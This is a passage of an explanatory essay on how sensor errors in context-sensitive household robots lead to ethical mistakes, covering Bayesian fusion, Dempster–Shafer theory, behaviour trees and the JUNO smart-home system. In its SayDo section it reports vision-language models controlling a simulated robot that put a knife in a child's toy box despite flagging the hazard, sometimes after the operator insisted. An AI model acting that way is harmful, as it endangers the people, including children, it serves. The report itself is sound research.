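# Robots that choose actions by context: how sensor errors change ethical decisions and how to limit the harm

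## What a context-sensitive robot decides

A context-sensitive robot follows different rules of conduct in different circumstances. It may talk at normal volume in a kitchen but keep quiet in a library, or hand a knife to an adult but not to a child. This design makes sense because very few actions are right everywhere. But the robot has to work out where it is and whom it is dealing with, using cameras, microphones and software that sometimes make mistakes. If it guesses wrong, it may do something that would have been right in another situation.

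Tuttösí, Zhang, Hughson and Lim (2024) designed a decision procedure for a household robot that people ask to fetch objects. The robot must decide whether to bring the object, and whether to bring it now. Their design was one of five entries in the Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022), which ran at ICRA, a large robotics conference. The first contest, held the year before, drew a single entry. It required entrants to program a simulated mobile robot to deliver items to people in a home, and its organisers describe it in *Roboethics as a Design Challenge*. The contest's website, *Ro-Man 2021- The Roboethics Competition*, gives examples of requests that most adults would easily know how to handle: a visitor asks for the homeowner's credit card, or an underage member of the family asks for an alcoholic drink.

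### One request for a knife

The fetch robot's procedure has five checks. The object ordering check covers earlier requests. It applies cool-down periods of 30 minutes and four hours, so a request from earlier in the afternoon can still affect the answer. The emotion check covers how the person asking feels. The object category check covers how risky the object is. Knives carry a "dangerous" tag, and medicines that someone could overdose on carry a "mind-altering" tag. The personal objects check covers belongings and privacy, where the household's administrator can set limits. The context check covers the person and the surroundings, such as the user's age or allergies, and can override what the other checks would allow.

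The tags on objects record dangers and also help the robot pick out which facts matter. A robot in a real house faces countless facts that might be relevant to a request, but almost none are. Picking out the relevant ones is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. The designers borrow an idea from psychology, the somatic marker, which is a quick feeling of good or bad that attaches to an option before any reasoning starts. A knife's negative tag serves as this marker, so the software examines a request for a knife more closely than a request for a towel.

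Suppose someone in the kitchen asks for the bread knife. The robot checks earlier requests and finds no cool-down still running. It then estimates the person's emotion as two quantities: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. A furious person has low valence and high arousal. Emotion matters here because the knife's category is "dangerous", and the designers want the robot to consider carefully before it gives a dangerous object to someone feeling an intense emotion. This person seems calm. The knife belongs to the whole household, so no privacy setting prevents the robot from bringing it. The last check is the context. If the person is an adult making dinner, the robot brings the knife. If the person is six years old and alone, it should not, even if the child is calm.

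To decide, the robot must know who is asking, that person's age group, valence and arousal, which room they are in, whether an adult is present, and what the previous request was. The robot can log requests itself, but if a cool-down applies to one person rather than the whole household, the log is only as reliable as the robot's face or voice recognition was at the time of the earlier request.

The designers assume that sensors for all of these facts exist. They arrange the checks in a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that also lets the robot display its reasons as it goes, but they report no test of the design with accurate or faulty sensors. This is understandable, because the contest asked for a written policy first and left the programming to a separate hackathon. Still, the designers specify what a robot should do in a known context but do not establish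 how often the robot would know the context. Other entries have the same gap. EthioFetch, for example, has the robot check that both the requester and the recipient have permission to access the object, which assumes that it can identify them. The Ethical Home Robot relies on the requester's "cognitive state", which is presumably harder to read from a camera image than age.

Robots with some of the necessary equipment are already on the market. 1X is taking preorders for a humanoid called Neo at $20,000, or $499 a month, and Merritt (2026) lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among its chores. 1X claims on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot has a pair of fisheye cameras, four microphones and a memory for personal details, and that it understands human gestures and expressions. The published specifications include the torque accuracy of the robot's drives (2%) but not how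 often it misreads an expression.

A *contextual sensor* is a sensor, together with its software, that detects features of the surroundings or the people in them, such as the type of room, someone's age or emotion, or the presence of others. Its output is usually a category, such as "child", "angry" or "kitchen", that no instrument measures directly. Robots also carry many sensors that measure their own bodies, such as the angle of a joint or the acceleration of a limb, and engineers know how to specify those.

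### Situations and contexts

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into software, has not always accounted for context. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) presents a formal model of an "ethical consequence engine", a program that rates the outcomes of a robot's possible actions for the people nearby and for the robot itself. The model's language could not distinguish contexts, so an outcome counted as equally bad in all circumstances. For example, "a person is now holding a knife" would get the same rating whether the person is a cook or a toddler. People do not seem to judge this way. An article on Robohub, a robotics news site, describes a pilot survey whose respondents' views on proper robot behaviour depended heavily on the context and on communication between the people and the robot. A pilot survey is weak evidence for any exact claim, but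 the general result is unsurprising.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a context from a situation. A *situation* is one specific problem, with a particular time, place, people and circumstances. A *context* is a set of situations that have similar features and to which the same "ethical encoding" applies, meaning the same values or rules for the machine to reason with. For example, Maria asking for the bread knife in her kitchen at ten past six on Tuesday is a situation. It belongs to the context "an adult is asking", along with many other situations.

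Under this definition, the rules determine the boundaries between contexts. The colour of Maria's jumper is part of the situation, but the robot can ignore it because no rule depends on it. Her age matters only because the household wants children to be treated differently. If the household decides that teenagers may have knives too, the boundary moves from eighteen to thirteen, and the robot's age sensor has to distinguish twelve from thirteen instead of seventeen from eighteen, which may well be harder for the same sensor.

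One situation can also fall under several contexts at once. A child may ask the robot something in the kitchen, in the evening, with a parent at the table. Dennis and colleagues consider a smart home where it can be night while the children are awake and a parent wants to wrap presents, and a fire can break out at the same time. A context can be as simple as a location or as complex as a person's physical, social and emotional state.

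The example of the lights shows how a small difference in context can change which action is right. It is dark outside in both the evening and at night, and switching off the lamp leaves the room equally dark, but people generally need to see in the evening and not at night. Switching off the lamp at night therefore saves electricity without inconveniencing anyone, while doing so in the evening leaves someone struggling to find the door. A system that mistakes evening for night will make this error even if its rule for night is correct.

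Dennis and colleagues attach a logical test, called a guard formula, to each context the smart home might be in, such as night. They openly assume that a simple process of perception and logical reasoning decides whether the test holds, which is reasonable because their purpose is to check the agent's reasoning. Using automatic verification software, they showed that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. This theorem remains true even if a smoke detector fails during a real fire and the agent, not believing there is a fire, leaves the family inside.

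### From a reading to a harm

The distance between the world and the robot's belief about it makes it necessary to keep two contexts apart. The *true context* is the one the robot is in. The *inferred context* is the one it concludes it is in. When they differ, there has been a *misclassification*. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each inferred context, or to each state of belief about the context. (The fetch robot's designers use the word for each of their five parts. In the sense given here, the five are checks inside a single policy.)

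Four steps lead from the sensors to the consequences. A contextual sensor produces a reading, such as "this face looks like a child's". The robot infers the context from one or more readings, and its policy selects an action for that context. The robot carries out that action in the true context, where it may or may not cause harm. Problems can start at any of these steps.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, divide a similar path into more steps. In their example, a robot carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. They distinguish the task, the safety requirement (no spilling on anyone), the rule or constraint that represents the requirement in software, the evidence about the load and the bystanders, the action the robot selects, and what physically happens. Success at one step does not imply success at the next. For example,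 the rule may leave out the dog, or the robot may have last checked for people before somebody walked in. They also note that the safety of delivering an object depends on who receives it, which is the problem the fetch robot faces.

Tsai and colleagues discuss CORE, a system that infers rules from camera images and keeps a robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures arose because the system had misunderstood the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials is a small number, but the result fits the worry about inferred contexts rather well.

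A larger experiment shows that a correct inference may not be enough. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as robot controllers. In one task, a person wants the cutting board and asks the robot to move the knife lying on it. Moving the knife would usually be helpful, but here the only free surface is a child's toy box. When the models gave a single answer about what to do or a plan for doing it, they put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes. When they issued robot commands one at a time and saw the results, they did so in 69 of 120. Both counts include episodes in which a model at first declined but gave in when the operator insisted.

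The information that revealed the hazard was in the model's input throughout. Across all eleven tasks, the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. Better sensors would not have helped in those episodes, because the model had already identified the danger. The share was lower, 55%, in episodes with step-by-step control, where Alt's classifier also had less text to go on. The overall rise in unsafe actions between chat and robot control, however, came from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. The robot was also simulated. Despite these limits, not every bad action can be blamed on a misread context.

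*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) reports a user study in which a real robot arm helped people prepare a meal. When it held a sharp knife and a person came near, it turned the blade away and kept its distance. When the person was far off or the robot held no knife, it moved without that restriction. Participants consistently perceived it as safe. This is arguably an easy case, because the robot only had to detect what it was holding and whether somebody was close, and a false alarm about closeness would only make it turn the blade away unnecessarily. Judging whether a person is fourteen or nineteen is harder, and a mistake can lead the robot to give a knife to someone too young to have it.

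### What makes the decision ethical

Many of a household robot's decisions, such as which way to go around a table, have no moral significance. Here, a decision counts as ethical if it affects someone's safety, privacy, autonomy or access to help, whether or not the robot has moral understanding or can be blamed when things go wrong.

The list is wider than the one Tsai and colleagues use, which covers only physical harm to people, animals, property and the robot, and includes privacy only when it leads to physical harm. That limit is sensible for a paper on physical safety, but it would leave out half of the fetch robot's work. Bringing a visitor the owner's credit card injures nobody. Refusing to give a woman her own kitchen knife because the software mistook her for a child doesn't directly injure anyone either, but it overrides a choice that was hers to make. If she had asked for her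 medicine, the refusal could also cut her off from help she needs. A robot that counted only injuries would treat refusal as harmless, but whether it is harmless is a difficult question.

### An adult or a child

A simplified version of the knife request, without emotion, ownership, allergies or cool-downs, is enough to follow an error along the whole chain. An adult or a child, alone with a household robot, asks it for a kitchen knife. The household's rule is that adults may have the knife and children may not. The robot has two contextual sensors for age. One uses a camera to judge age from the face, and the other uses a microphone to judge it from the voice. Each reports "adult" or "child".

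The person is either an adult or a child, and the robot may infer either one, so there are four possible cases. In two of them, the robot classifies the person correctly and hands the knife to an adult or withholds it from a child. In the other two, it either gives the knife to a child it mistook for an adult or withholds it from an adult it mistook for a child. The rule is not at fault in either error, since each action would have been correct for the person the robot believed it was serving.

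Treating adults and children differently makes the robot worth having in a kitchen, but it also exposes people to the sensors' mistakes. A robot that gave the knife to everyone who asked, or to no one, would be unaffected by errors in sensing age, but the first policy would give knives to children and the second would make the robot useless to a cook. The amount of exposure depends partly on what the robot does with its two readings. Face and voice may both indicate an adult, both indicate a child, or disagree in either direction, and in each case the robot has to judge who is asking.

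## How several sensors are combined to infer the context

When the household robot's face and voice classifiers disagree, the robot needs to know how often each classifier is right and how often children ask for knives, because counting votes cannot resolve the disagreement. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine these facts. It works back from the probability of the readings in each context to the *posterior probability* of each context, which is how probable that context is given the readings.

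### Two readings of one person

Suppose that one request in five comes from a child. The face classifier is right 90% of the time and the voice classifier 80%, for adults and children alike. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake about the face makes a mistake about the voice no more likely. (In a real house this last assumption often fails.)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests come from children and 800 from adults. The face classifier labels 180 of the 200 children correctly, but the voice classifier mislabels a fifth of those 180 as adults, so only the face classifier reports a child for 36 of the children. The face classifier also mistakes 80 of the 800 adults for children, and the voice classifier correctly labels 64 of those 80 as adults. In total, there are 100 requests where only the face classifier reports a child, and 36 of them come from children, so the posterior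 probability of a child is 0.36. The same counting gives the probabilities for the other three combinations of readings.

| Face classifier | Voice classifier | Children | Adults | Posterior probability of a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | adult | 4 | 576 | 0.007 |
| adult | child | 16 | 144 | 0.10 |
| child | adult | 36 | 64 | 0.36 |
| child | child | 144 | 16 | 0.90 |

Odds make the calculation shorter. Before any reading, the odds of a child are 1 to 4. The face classifier reports "child" nine times as often for a child as for an adult (0.9 against 0.1), so a "child" report multiplies the odds by nine. A "child" report from the voice classifier multiplies them by four. With both reports, the odds are 1/4 × 9 × 4 = 9, or nine to one, which is a probability of 0.90. An "adult" report divides the odds by the same factor instead. If the face classifier reports "child" and the voice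 classifier reports "adult", the odds are 1/4 × 9 ÷ 4 = 9/16, which is again a probability of 0.36. A third sensor would add one more multiplication.

A classifier with 90% accuracy can report a child while an adult remains the better guess, partly because of the voice reading and partly because of the starting probability, which statisticians call the prior. Adults ask four times as often, so even a small share of mistakes about them produces many false reports of a child. If children made half of the requests, the same pair of readings would put the probability of a child at 0.69. If they made one in a hundred, even two reports of "child" would leave it at only 0.27. A manufacturer that uses the same prior in every home will therefore have the wrong one in many of them, however good its cameras are.

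A robot that kept only the most probable label would store "adult" whether the probability that the person is a child was 0.007 or 0.36, although handing over a knife is much riskier in the second case. With both sensors, it would be right in 928 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 900 using the face classifier alone. But it would mistake 56 of the 200 children for adults, up from 20. The second sensor therefore improves overall accuracy but makes the more dangerous error more common, unless the robot uses the posterior itself to choose an action.

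### Sound and vision on a real campus

Nigam and Riek (2015), in *Social Context Perception for Mobile Robots*, tested whether a robot could combine sound and images to recognise what kind of place it was in. Their remote-controlled wheeled robot carried a Kinect camera and a voice recorder around a university student centre and library, approaching people to ask whether it was a good time to interrupt them. The software had to use the ten seconds of recordings before each encounter to work out whether the robot was in a study area, a dining area or a lobby. Both buildings contained all three, so a map could not be used to identify the setting.

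The software was trained on 60 encounters and tested on 109 others. With images alone, the best classifier was right on 78.07% of the test samples. With sound alone it was right on 74.31%, and with both on 75.13%, so adding sound to the images made it slightly less accurate.

The sound classifier identified the location correctly in 74.31% of the 1,090 test samples. A program that always answered "lobby" would have got the same score, because 810 of the samples came from lobbies. The software also had to judge whether interrupting was appropriate. Its best score on that task was 70.64%, the same as always answering "inappropriate", which was correct for 770 samples. These scores give little evidence that the sound classifier had learned anything useful about either question.

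The way Nigam and Riek combined the two sources may partly explain this result. They joined 7 measurements of sound and 512 of the image into one list and trained a classifier on it. In the knife example, the known error rates determine how much each reading counts. Here the classifier had to learn the weights from 600 samples, ten from each of 60 encounters. Nigam and Riek suggest explicit weighting as an improvement.

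In their earlier results, their first classifier identified the context 87% of the time when tested on held-back portions of its original dataset, but only 52% of the time on the later encounters. Neighbouring seconds of the same encounter had probably ended up in both the training and the test portions, which made the first test much too easy. A robot that used the 87% figure in Bayes' rule would have trusted its sensors far too much.

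### Evidence over time

A robot's camera usually produces a stream of images, each of which yields a new reading. If the robot relabelled the room after every image, a classifier with 80% accuracy would change the label every few readings, and the robot's behaviour might change with it. Engineers reduce this flicker by filtering the readings over time, often with a *hidden Markov model*. The context is "hidden" because the robot must infer it from the readings. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next context depends only on the present one.

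The filter repeats two steps. It first shifts a little probability towards the other contexts, since the robot may have moved or the situation may have changed. Then it applies Bayes' rule to the new reading, using the shifted probabilities as the prior. This keeps the old evidence in the calculation without the robot storing every image.

Suppose a robot receives one reading a second and must tell a living room from a bathroom, where the household wants its camera off. The classifier is right 80% of the time, and the model uses a 1% chance each second that the robot moves to the other room. After a long run of "living room" readings, the estimated probability that the robot is in the bathroom settles at about 0.3%. A single mistaken "bathroom" reading raises it only to 5%, so the label remains "living room", as the designer intended.

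If the robot really does follow somebody into the bathroom and every reading there is correct, the probability it assigns to the bathroom rises to 5%, then 20%, then 51%. The label changes only at the third reading, so the robot keeps filming until then. Three readings in a row are all correct only about half the time, so the delay will often be longer. If the designer assumes that changes of room are ten times rarer, the label becomes even steadier, but the robot needs five correct readings in a row to change it. The right setting depends on how bad it is to apply the old room's rules in the new room for a few seconds.

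Accumulated evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Twenty images of the same misleading shower curtain are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, but a simple filter treats them as independent and assigns a very high probability to the context they suggest.

*How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) describes a different way to pool readings, for a simulated agent that has to answer questions about where it has been. For each segment of the route, the system computes the fraction of images that contain each type of object, and the fraction that a vision-language model assigned to each of four rooms or left unassigned. One bad image barely changes these fractions, which a statistical model fitted to 17,664 segments then turns into a room label. However, the simulator signals when the agent crosses a doorway, whereas a robot in a house would have to detect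 this itself, which the filter above was slow to do.

### Ignorance and even odds

A robot may assign a probability of 0.5 that a request comes from a child because it has good readings that balance out, or because it is too dark to get useful readings and half the requests in the household come from children. The probability is the same in both cases, but a Bayesian designer can keep a separate record of how much evidence went into it.

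Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, building on Arthur Dempster's earlier work, distinguishes missing evidence from balanced evidence. The software distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of possibilities, and it may put some of that mass on "adult or child", which favours neither. The *belief* in "child" is the mass on "child" alone. The *plausibility* of "child" is all the mass that does not rule out a child. If the face classifier puts 0.6 on "child", 0.1 on "adult" and 0.3 on "adult or child", then "child" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9. In total darkness, all the mass goes on "adult or child", so "child" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. When the evidence is balanced, both values are 0.5.

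To combine two sensors, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they total 1. Like multiplying odds, this assumes that the sources are independent. Daniel, in a paper on combining belief functions, lists dependence among the frequently misunderstood aspects of the subject.

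Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, noted that the theory was attracting considerable attention in AI as a way to handle uncertainty in expert systems. He had already found a case that has been a problem for the theory ever since, in which two doctors examine the same patient. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, uses a version in which one doctor assigns a belief of 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. The theory's combination rule multiplies these values and discards the products for conflicting diagnoses, which are meningitis with concussion (0.81), meningitis with tumour (0.09) and tumour with concussion (0.09). These add up to 0.99 of the total. Only the product for tumour remains, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the rule scales it up to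 1. The combined result is therefore that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought unlikely.

The same thing can happen in a kitchen if the robot distinguishes three age groups. If the face classifier assigns 0.9 to "adult" and 0.1 to "teenager", and the voice classifier assigns 0.9 to "child" and 0.1 to "teenager", the robot calculates that the person is certainly a teenager.

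Defenders of the rule blame how Zadeh set up the case. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial by a retired statistician, follows a 2005 paper by Haenni and points out that each doctor left one disease off the list. If the patient has what one doctor or the other diagnosed, the rule gives the tumour a plausibility of only about 2%. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved.

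Dezert and colleagues designed a circuit in which two branches, one for each doctor, feed three lamps. In simulation, the lamps received 45%, 45% and 10% of the current, which the researchers take as evidence against Dempster's rule. I don't think this should persuade many engineers, because currents from two branches add up, so a circuit of this kind was always going to produce an average. Averaging is also a poor way to combine independent sensors. If two classifiers each assign 0.9 to "child", their average is still 0.9, so their agreement doesn't make the robot any more confident.

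The zeros cause most of the error. A face classifier that gives "child" a mass of 0 rules out a child completely, which no kitchen camera can justify. Suppose each classifier instead gives 0.01 to the group it had excluded and 0.09 to "teenager". The rule then gives "teenager" 31% and the other two groups 34.5% each, which fairly reflects how strongly the classifiers disagree. Bayes' rule with equal priors produces the same figures if the designer treats the masses as likelihoods, so switching to it would not correct false certainty in the robot's sensors.

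Another example from Dezert and colleagues is more worrying for a robot because the output looks normal. In the kitchen version, the face classifier puts 0.6 on "child" and 0.4 on "child or teenager". The voice classifier puts half its mass on "adult" and divides the rest between "child or teenager" and "any age". Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and returns exactly the face classifier's original masses, so the voice evidence for an adult has no effect on the result. A designer who uses the rule should at least keep the amount of conflict, here 0.5, as a warning that the sensors disagree.

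### Places the robot has never seen

Probability theory and Dempster–Shafer theory both distribute belief over a list of contexts written in advance. If the true context is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the robot may be very confident in the listed context that fits the sensor data best, even if the fit is poor. A wide Dempster–Shafer interval does not solve this, because it expresses uncertainty only among listed possibilities, such as "adult or child". The robot needs a separate way to recognize that its context is not on the list.

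Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, built this option into Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. They drove it by hand through ten locations on the Penn State campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each, Pepper turned its head and filmed the surroundings with one low-resolution camera. A neural network already trained on a large collection of photographs of places converted each image into a list of numbers. The software grouped similar images and stored the average of each group, called a centroid. It then generated examples from these groups to train a small classifier that identified familiar categories. Using generated examples let it learn new places without keeping the old images.

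The test for an unknown place was simpler. If the new images were too far from every stored centroid, Pepper treated the category as new and asked a person for its name. (The paper's description puts an unknown place "below" the distance threshold, but this appears to be a slip, since a small distance means a close match.)

Five of the locations belonged to categories that Pepper had encountered before, and five to categories that were new to it. Pepper correctly identified four of the five locations in each group, but with so few trials, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. Pepper also needed about 47 seconds at each location, including about five to confirm the label with a person. The experiment showed that a robot can notice a new kind of place and learn its name on the spot, but it did not establish how often this would work. Ayub and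 Wagner left it to future work to have the robot act on the rules it had learned for each place.

The threshold is hard to set. The two bathrooms on the route looked very different, so a strict threshold would leave the second one labelled as unknown, but a loose one might let a laboratory with a sink pass as a kitchen. Adding sensors can make the two cases easier to separate, for instance if the laboratory sounds nothing like a kitchen, but it does not remove the problem.

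Some newer systems go back to a fixed list. *MCNav* (2026) uses a vision-language model to help a four-legged robot find objects, and prompts the model to choose the room from a predefined list. One prompt also requires a probability and gives "bedroom" at 0.95 as a sample answer. If such a list has no entry for "greenhouse" or "none of these", the model has to label a greenhouse as some other room. Unlike the 0.90 in the knife example, the 0.95 is a number the model writes as part of its answer, and only testing can show whether rooms labelled "bedroom" at 0.95 are bedrooms 95% of the time.

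### Vision-language models as context classifiers

A vision-language model can combine the cues and infer the context in one step if the robot sends it an image and asks what is happening. Nobody has to train a separate classifier for each room or activity. However, the model combines the cues internally, so the designer can't see whether the face and the clothes suggested different contexts.

In *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), Pepper also received this upgrade and held conversations in five settings using a model from the company Mistral. In a living room, it recognised a bookshelf and a person drinking from a cup, asked whether the person liked to read, and later concluded that they were probably taking a break from reading. This is much richer than the label "library". But the experimenters chose the human partner's clothes and utensils to suit each setting, so all the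 clues suggested the same context. Conflicting clues, such as a person in a suit making dinner, would have been a better test.

Published accuracies vary widely with the task. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on situations in which somebody follows or breaks a social norm. The best, GPT-4o, was right 98.75% of the time when given text descriptions and 92.5% when given images. The difference roughly measures how much accuracy is lost in perceiving the situation rather than reasoning about it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones may well do better with both text and images.

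*See Something, Say Something* (2026) reports that a mobile robot correctly detected 80% of hazards when its software considered the surrounding context, against 70% when it considered only which objects were present. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Uncertainty Alignment for Robotic Scene Understanding* (2025) reports a similar weakness in object lists, based on a test that classified 100 indoor scenes by room. Language models that received only text struggled with rooms that contain similar objects, and adding visual features helped. A desk, a lamp and a chair could be in an office or a teenager's bedroom, and a household may well have different rules for the two.

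The choice of test images can affect accuracy scores more than the choice of model. *DeepSight* (2026) classifies scenes from depth images, which record distance rather than colour. It scored 67.0% on 1,000 images from one collection and 38.4% on 1,000 from another, and beat its nearest competitor by less than two percentage points on both. A buyer who read only the higher score would expect about two in three classifications to be correct, when most might be wrong.

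People also make mistakes when inferring context, so a model's accuracy should be compared with theirs rather than with 100%. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) tested models on questions about scenes in which a robot moves among pedestrians. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did about as well as the average person but clearly worse than the consensus of several people. It also did worse than a baseline of hand-written rules. The models were relatively better at questions about social interaction than at questions about where people were, though I think a robot holding a knife has more need of the second skill.

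None of these scores can be used directly in the knife calculation. Bayes' rule requires two error rates, both measured in the kind of house where the robot will work. One is how often the model reports "adult" when a child is present, and the other is how often it makes the opposite mistake. A single accuracy figure combines the two. A designer who had measured both could treat the model's answer as another reading and multiply the odds as before.

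A wrong description of the scene does not always lead to a wrong action. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a model was used to choose a robot's responses based on where people were looking. An expert judged the model's descriptions correct in 65 of 108 cases (60%) under each of two prompting methods. The chosen actions were correct in 79 cases under one method and 80 under the other (about 73% and 74%). Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which accepted a tentative, probing action whenever the scene was ambiguous. Many mistakes about a scene also don't change what the robot should do. For example, a robot that mistakes a woman's tea for coffee can still hand her the bread knife.

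## How the inferred context selects the action

Mistaking tea for coffee is harmless because no rule about knives depends on the drink. When a rule does depend on the context, the effect of a mistake varies with how the designer built the rule into the robot. The designs below range from simple branching programs to robots that negotiate over who takes the lift. Most treat the inferred context as fact, and their designers mostly tested them with correct contexts.

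### Behaviour trees

The fetch robot's five checks form a behaviour tree, a structure that roboticists adopted from video games and still use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), for example, describes behaviour trees for robots that walk and handle objects.

The program repeatedly sends a signal, called a tick, from the root of the tree towards the ends of its branches. Each branch ends in a condition, which tests whether something is true, or an action, which makes the robot do something. Conditions and actions return success or failure, but an action that is still under way returns "running". *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) notes that a condition never returns "running".

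The nodes in between determine where the tick goes next. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a standard introduction, explains the two most important types. A *sequence* runs its branches from left to right and stops at the first failure, so it succeeds only if every branch does. A *fallback* runs its branches in the same order but stops at the first success, so it fails only if every branch does.

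Suppose a guest asks a robot for a drink, and the household's rule is wine for adults and juice for children. The designer can use a fallback with two branches. The left branch is a sequence containing the condition "the guest is an adult" and the action "bring wine". The right branch is the action "bring juice". The guest gets wine if the condition succeeds and juice if it fails.

If the robot has mistaken a fifteen-year-old for an adult, the condition succeeds and the robot brings wine. The tree runs as it would for a real adult, so a log of its ticks would not show the mistake. The condition also discards any uncertainty in the sensor readings, because the nodes that follow it receive only success or failure.

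The nodes usually share a memory called the *blackboard*. According to *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024), each node could in principle have its own, but in most implementations all the nodes refer to a single data structure. This is efficient because the face classifier can run once and write "guest: adult" for every other node to read, but a wrong entry then affects every later check that reads it. The same entry might determine whether the guest may have wine, whether the robot may leave a hot pan within reach, and whether the robot treats a toddler in the room as supervised. One misclassified face could therefore defeat all three safeguards, even though they appear separate in a diagram of the tree.

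A *parallel* node runs all its branches at once and can require a minimum number of them to succeed. A designer could use it to require that two out of three age checks agree. This helps if the checks use different sensors, but not if all three read the same blackboard entry, because then they will always agree.

The order of the branches can also change what the robot does when a reading is missing. If the designer reverses the drinks rule, the left branch contains the condition "the guest is a child" and the action "bring juice", and the right branch is "bring wine". With accurate readings and a full fridge, everyone gets the same drink as before. But if the camera is blocked and the blackboard has no entry for age, the condition will probably fail and the robot will bring wine, whereas with the original tree it would have brought juice.

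The reversed tree can also make the robot serve wine to a guest it has correctly recognised as a child. If the robot cannot find any juice, the action fails, so the whole left branch fails and the fallback moves on to the wine. The fallback responds the same way whether the guest failed the test or the robot failed to complete the action. Adding the condition "the guest is an adult" immediately before "bring wine" would fix both problems.

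The robot may also receive a better reading after it has started to act. *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024) distinguishes an ordinary sequence from a *reactive* one. While an action is running, an ordinary sequence sends each new tick straight to that action, whereas a reactive sequence first rechecks all the earlier conditions. If the guest turns towards the camera while the robot is fetching the wine, and the classifier changes its entry to "child", only the reactive sequence will stop the delivery. However, a single bad reading can also interrupt a correct delivery. And if nothing has updated the blackboard, the repeated check reads the same wrong entry.

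### The evening lamp

JUNO, the smart-home system that Dennis and colleagues built, uses the context to change the value of outcomes. When a guard formula such as "it is night" is true, JUNO updates its ethical encoding, which can include a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how good or bad that outcome is. JUNO then passes the updated encoding to a separate ethical reasoner that determines which actions are permissible.

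In the simplest lighting example, having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night. Every ten minutes the system checks the lamp. If the lamp is on, the system adds up the utilities of switching it off, and switches it off if the total is above 0.

| True context | Inferred context | Calculated total for switching off | What the system does | Actual total |
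|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | day | 1 | switches off | 1 |
| evening | evening | 1 − 10 = −9 | leaves on | 0 |
| night | night | 1 + 0 = 1 | switches off | 1 |
| evening | night | 1 + 0 = 1 | switches off | −9 |
| evening | day | 1 | switches off | −9 |
| night | evening | 1 − 10 = −9 | leaves on | 0 |

When the system mistakes evening for night, it correctly predicts that the room will be dark but gives the darkness a utility of 0, so it switches off the lamp. If somebody switches the lamp back on, the system switches it off again at the next check, and keeps doing so as long as it infers the wrong context.

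Mistaking evening for day has the same result, even though the two contexts have the same utilities. The robot predicts that switching off a lamp during the day will not affect visibility, so it leaves the −10 out of its calculation. Confusing two contexts with identical utilities can therefore be dangerous if the robot also uses the context to predict the effects of its actions.

Mistaking evening for night leads to an action that scores 9 worse than the right one, while mistaking night for evening leads to one that scores only 1 worse. A careful person who was unsure of the time would leave the lamp on. But JUNO treats each context as either true or false, so it cannot take the difference between these errors into account.

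### Missing facts and the do-nothing default

JUNO tests its guard formulas against a list of current beliefs using the *closed-world assumption*, so anything not on the list counts as false. This makes the tests fast, but the system treats "no smoke detected" and "the smoke detector is broken" the same. In both cases "fire" is missing from the list, so JUNO proceeds as if there were no fire.

Failing to detect a context can also cause a robot to act. Before each decision, JUNO returns to a default model and applies the updates for each context it infers. In one model from Dennis and colleagues, being able to see is worth 10 by default and using electricity is worth −1. The night context changes the value of seeing to 0. If JUNO detects night, turning on the lights is worth 0 − 1 = −1, so it leaves them off. If it fails to detect night, the default values apply and turning on the lights is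 worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it would turn them on while the family slept.

JUNO has a "do nothing" action for cases in which the ethical reasoner permits no other action. This default gives little protection against uncertainty, because the reasoner will usually still permit another action when the context is wrong or missing. The utilitarian reasoner always permits at least one action, since it permits whichever has the highest total. Only a reasoner that can veto every option can trigger the default. Doing nothing is also a poor response to an emergency such as a house fire.

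The other reasoner that Dennis and colleagues used can veto options under Kant's principle that nobody should serve merely as a means to someone else's end. In their example, the system can quiet noisy children by turning on a games console. The utilitarian version does this whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version does it only for the presents, because the children will benefit from those. If the system mistakes a parent watching television for one wrapping presents, the utilitarian version's action stays the same, but the Kantian version turns on the console in violation of Kant's principle. An ethical rule that draws finer distinctions can therefore require more accurate sensors.

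### The fire proof

Dennis and colleagues proved that both the utilitarian and the Kantian versions of the agent will eventually try to evacuate if they believe there is a fire. They used a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of a system.

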